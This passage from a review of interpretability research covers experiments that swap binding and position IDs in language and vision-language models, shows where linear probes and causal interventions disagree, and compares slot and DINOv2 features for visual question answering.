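With two countries to choose from, a confused model would still be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags also tests whether the errors came from damage to the activations. It changes more of the activations than swapping one set, yet it restores the right answers, because each name again shares a tag with its own country.

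A probe could have decoded a tag from the word "France" even if the model paired names and countries by their order in the passage. To test whether the model relied on order, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes of the names and countries so that they seemed to trade places, but the model's answers barely changed.

The tags also work outside the task that produced them. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the original differences, 80% with those from a task about fruits, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors (chance is 33%). However, differences from a task with longer attributes reached only 47%, and they found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that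 earlier studies of a related mechanism, based on position, either tested it too narrowly or found only a weak causal effect.

### Swaps in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes image patches from a vision encoder to a language model, so the same kind of swap can test how it handles objects. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of four coloured shapes in a 2 × 2 grid and asked for the colour of one shape. They proposed that the model first represents the shape's location as a "position ID", then uses this ID to retrieve the colour from the right patches.

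In an attention head, each patch has a key, a vector that helps determine how much other tokens attend to that patch. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two places in the grid, then swapped the objects' position information by adding this difference to one object's keys and subtracting it from the other's. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The edit was much less effective in earlier layers or in all layers at once. A probe can find position information in many layers, but it can't identify the layers where the model uses that information to answer.

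Assouel and colleagues also edited the model's internal state to study its mistakes. The model often fails to name the missing object when the objects in a scene share colours and shapes. They replaced its state at the last word of the prompt with an average state from easier scenes where the missing object was in the same place. In a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% in the easier scenes. They conclude that degraded position IDs cause many of the errors. This is plausible, but the edit also supplies the correct location, which should help whatever caused the error.

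In the published version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) extended the work to seven models and to realistic renderings of two animals. Edits at each of the three processing stages they identified made the models name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time. That figure is for the edit strength and number of heads that worked best, so it is somewhat optimistic. The IDs also transferred between tasks. Adding IDs estimated from scene descriptions made five models better at questions such as which colour is directly above a given object.

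Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, show that a probe's success does not guarantee that an intervention on the same patches will change the model's answer. Their images show three objects in a row or column. Linear probes decoded each object's place in the order almost perfectly from the object's own patches. But when Cui and colleagues swapped the patches of the left and right squares, with colours matched so that only the information about order changed, the model's answer did not reliably change. It switched only when they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, because the model could get the order from the background too.

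They then removed the vision encoder's information about order by replacing each square's patches with those of the same square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background with that of an empty image. The model still did better than chance, and swapping only the squares' patches in layers 11 to 20 of the language model now changed its answers. So the language model can work out the order itself, but this ability hardly shows when the encoder supplies the same information.

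The finding seems to conflict with that of Assouel and colleagues, who changed the model's answers by editing only the objects' own patches. The difference may come from how the edits were made. Cui and colleagues edited the patches at one layer at a time, so later layers could recover the order from the unedited background. Assouel and colleagues edited the keys in many layers, at the point where the model retrieves the colour.

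Cui and colleagues also ran tests on photographs, where clean swaps are difficult. They added their probes' directions to every image patch to strengthen the information about order, and compared this with adding random directions.

| Direction added | Gemma-3-4B: errors corrected | Qwen2-VL-2B: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Order | 40.2% | 54.5% |

The comparison with random directions is needed because Cui and colleagues chose the strength separately for each question, which gives any direction several chances to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The comparison shows that about a quarter of the corrections could have come from this alone. The gains also remained when they chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on another.

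All these experiments test objects' positions more than the objects themselves. Swapping position IDs shows that a model finds an object's colour by its location, but not that the model gathers everything about the object into one component, as a slot would. A test of that would move an object's whole component, including its colour, shape and size, and check whether all the model's answers about the object change together.

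### Usefulness to a new model

Researchers often judge frozen features by training a new model on them. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2025) trained 684 transformers to answer questions about images using 15 kinds of representation, including DINOv2's patch features and slots made from them.

A two-layer transformer did better with slots than with patch features on two of the three synthetic datasets and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Transformers with five or more layers did almost as well with patch features as with slots. On GQA, the 15-layer transformers scored 51.3% with patch features and 51.1% with slots, compared with 40.6% for a model given only the questions. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's features contain the relevant information less explicitly,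 so extracting it takes a larger transformer.

Single vectors from a variational auto-encoder did much worse. A 20-layer transformer trained on these vectors from 320,000 images couldn't match a two-layer transformer trained on slots or DINOv2 features from 40,000 images. This is evidence against that kind of auto-encoder, but not against every single-vector code, since the CWM learns from video with a different objective.

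The results show what a new network can learn to do with a code, but the original network may not use the code in the same way. In the toy code (a + b, a − b), a new network could learn to predict collisions from the difference between the two positions, even if the original network uses only their sum.

A model can also use object information that doesn't help with a downstream task. A world model might depend on an object's velocity to predict the next frame, but that velocity wouldn't help another network answer questions about colour. Poor results on those questions would not be evidence that the world model ignores its objects.

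An engineer who wants to build a question-answering system on DINOv2 can judge it by the new network's accuracy, whether or not DINOv2 itself ever used the objects. Someone who wants to predict or control what a trained model will do needs to know whether the model uses them. Testing that requires editing the model's own internal representation and measuring its own output, with no retrained parts in between.
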